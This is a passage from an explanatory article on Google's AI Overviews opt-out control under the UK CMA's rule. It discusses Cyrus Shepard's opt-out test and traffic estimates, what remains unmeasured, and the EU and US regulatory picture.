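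Wilson-Beales also pointed out that the new reports cannot show how much traffic AI answers have displaced. Suppose the local newspaper gets 10 clicks from 500 impressions in AI Overviews, a rate of 2%, and its rate in Search overall is 1%. AI Overviews appear to perform better. But if the newspaper would have had 40 more clicks from its ordinary links without them, it is 30 clicks worse off.

The figures are more useful for deciding whether to opt out. The newspaper loses most of the clicks that an AI Overview displaces even if it opts out, so it mainly needs to know how many more clicks it would lose by doing so. Google now reports that number.

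### One site that left for four weeks

The most detailed public test of the control comes from Cyrus Shepard, who writes about search marketing and opted his own site out for 28 days. *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (Shepard, 2026) reports that the site disappeared from Google's AI answers within an hour, much faster than Google's help page had suggested. Its AI impressions fell from 500 to 1,000 a day to zero, and returned almost as quickly when he opted back in.

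In the search that Shepard used as an example, his site stayed first in the ordinary results and lost only its links in the AI answer. One search can't rule out a demotion in others, but he estimated that clicks on the site's ordinary links were only about 2.3% lower while it was opted out. A serious demotion would almost certainly have reduced them by more.

The loss of AI traffic was much larger. Google had not yet released its click figures, so Shepard compared the site's total clicks in the two periods. He estimated that AI features had a click-through rate of about 0.9% (plausibly 0.7% to 1.1%), more than double the site's overall rate of about 0.4%. AI features accounted for a tenth of the site's impressions but about 21% of its clicks.

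Shepard attributed the 2.3% to a "halo effect", in which people who see a site cited in the AI answer are more likely to click its ordinary link too. With that added, he estimated that the AI features contributed 23% of search clicks.

The numbers behind these percentages are small. At 750 AI impressions a day, the middle of Shepard's range, the site would have had about 30 search clicks a day, about seven of them from AI features. A loss of seven clicks a day over four weeks is probably too large to be chance, although a seasonal dip in traffic could explain part of it. The halo effect is only half a click a day, or about 15 over the whole test. Ordinary clicks would have totalled about 650 in that time, and a total of that size commonly varies by 25 or more by chance. Shepard did find the effect was strongest for the pages that appeared most in AI answers, which is some support for it.

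Even if the halo effect is real, it is tiny compared with the almost threefold difference in the marketing data that Cohen and Davies used. Shepard removed one site's citations without changing its pages, so his test separates the effect of a citation from the quality of the site better than the marketing data did. His test suggests that citations cause very little of the difference.

On the other hand, Shepard's site lost about a fifth of its search clicks, far more than the 3% that the local newspaper lost by opting out alone in the earlier example. Shepard had worked to get his site cited in AI answers, so it probably depends on them more than most sites do, and he warned against applying his results elsewhere. But for a site like his, the links in AI answers bring in a substantial share of search clicks.

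### What nobody has measured yet

Shepard's test measured his site's traffic, not whether searchers were worse off. A columnist in Search Engine Land argued that searchers barely notice when a site leaves. If the travel company Expedia opted out, people would still plan holidays, and Google would show them another company. This is probably true of holiday bookings, where many sites offer much the same thing, but less likely to be true of the roof survey. The columnist offered no measurements for either kind of search.

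There are no prominent public reports of users complaining that opt-outs have made Search confusing, and Google added the control without any obvious disruption. This is much weaker evidence about what would happen if many important publishers used the control, because they don't seem to have done so yet.

Better evidence should come from Google's compliance reports. Google has to submit them to the CMA every six months in the first year, then annually if the regulator is broadly satisfied. The first is due around December 2026. Google must include data on publishers' use of each control and explain how it has made sure the controls work. The CMA expects Google to publish a summary or a non-confidential version, but none seems to have appeared by early December. If the CMA has doubts about a report, it can demand more information, commission an outside expert or open an investigation.

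The CMA also plans to collect its own evidence on take-up, payment deals and what stops publishers from using the controls. It will track publishers' impressions, clicks and referrals. It may also count the links in AI answers and gather evidence on how much people trust those answers.

Nothing on that list directly measures whether AI answers get worse as sites opt out, the harm Google warned about. Trust comes closest, but people may keep trusting an answer that has lost its best source because they can't see what is missing.

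Google could measure quite well whether opt-outs make Search worse. It can work out which searches would have used an excluded page and compare people's behavior in those searches before and after the site opted out. If people searched again or gave the answer a thumbs down more often after the opt-out, the warning would have some support. The CMA could use its formal powers to ask for this comparison.

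### Europe and the United States

In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google's use of online content for AI breached competition law. The Commission does not seem to have announced a decision by early December 2026. The CMA, by contrast, could impose its rule without finding that Google had done anything wrong. It says it will take account of what happens elsewhere when it reviews the rule.

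The Commission did act against Google Search in 2026, but in a different case. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports a fine of €460 million under the Digital Markets Act, equal to 0.13% of the turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and orders covering nine of Google's search services. The finding did not cover AI Overviews, so it gave European publishers no right to opt out of them.

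American publishers have had less success. Judge Mehta refused in September 2025 to order an opt-out, and publishers' own legal challenges over AI Overviews had stalled by October 2026, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*.

Publishers in both places can nevertheless use the switch that Google built after the CMA's intervention, but the law guarantees them much less than the switch now offers. If Google withdrew it outside the UK, a newspaper in Ohio could still keep its reporting out of the AI Overviews people see in Manchester, but not out of those its own readers see in Ohio.
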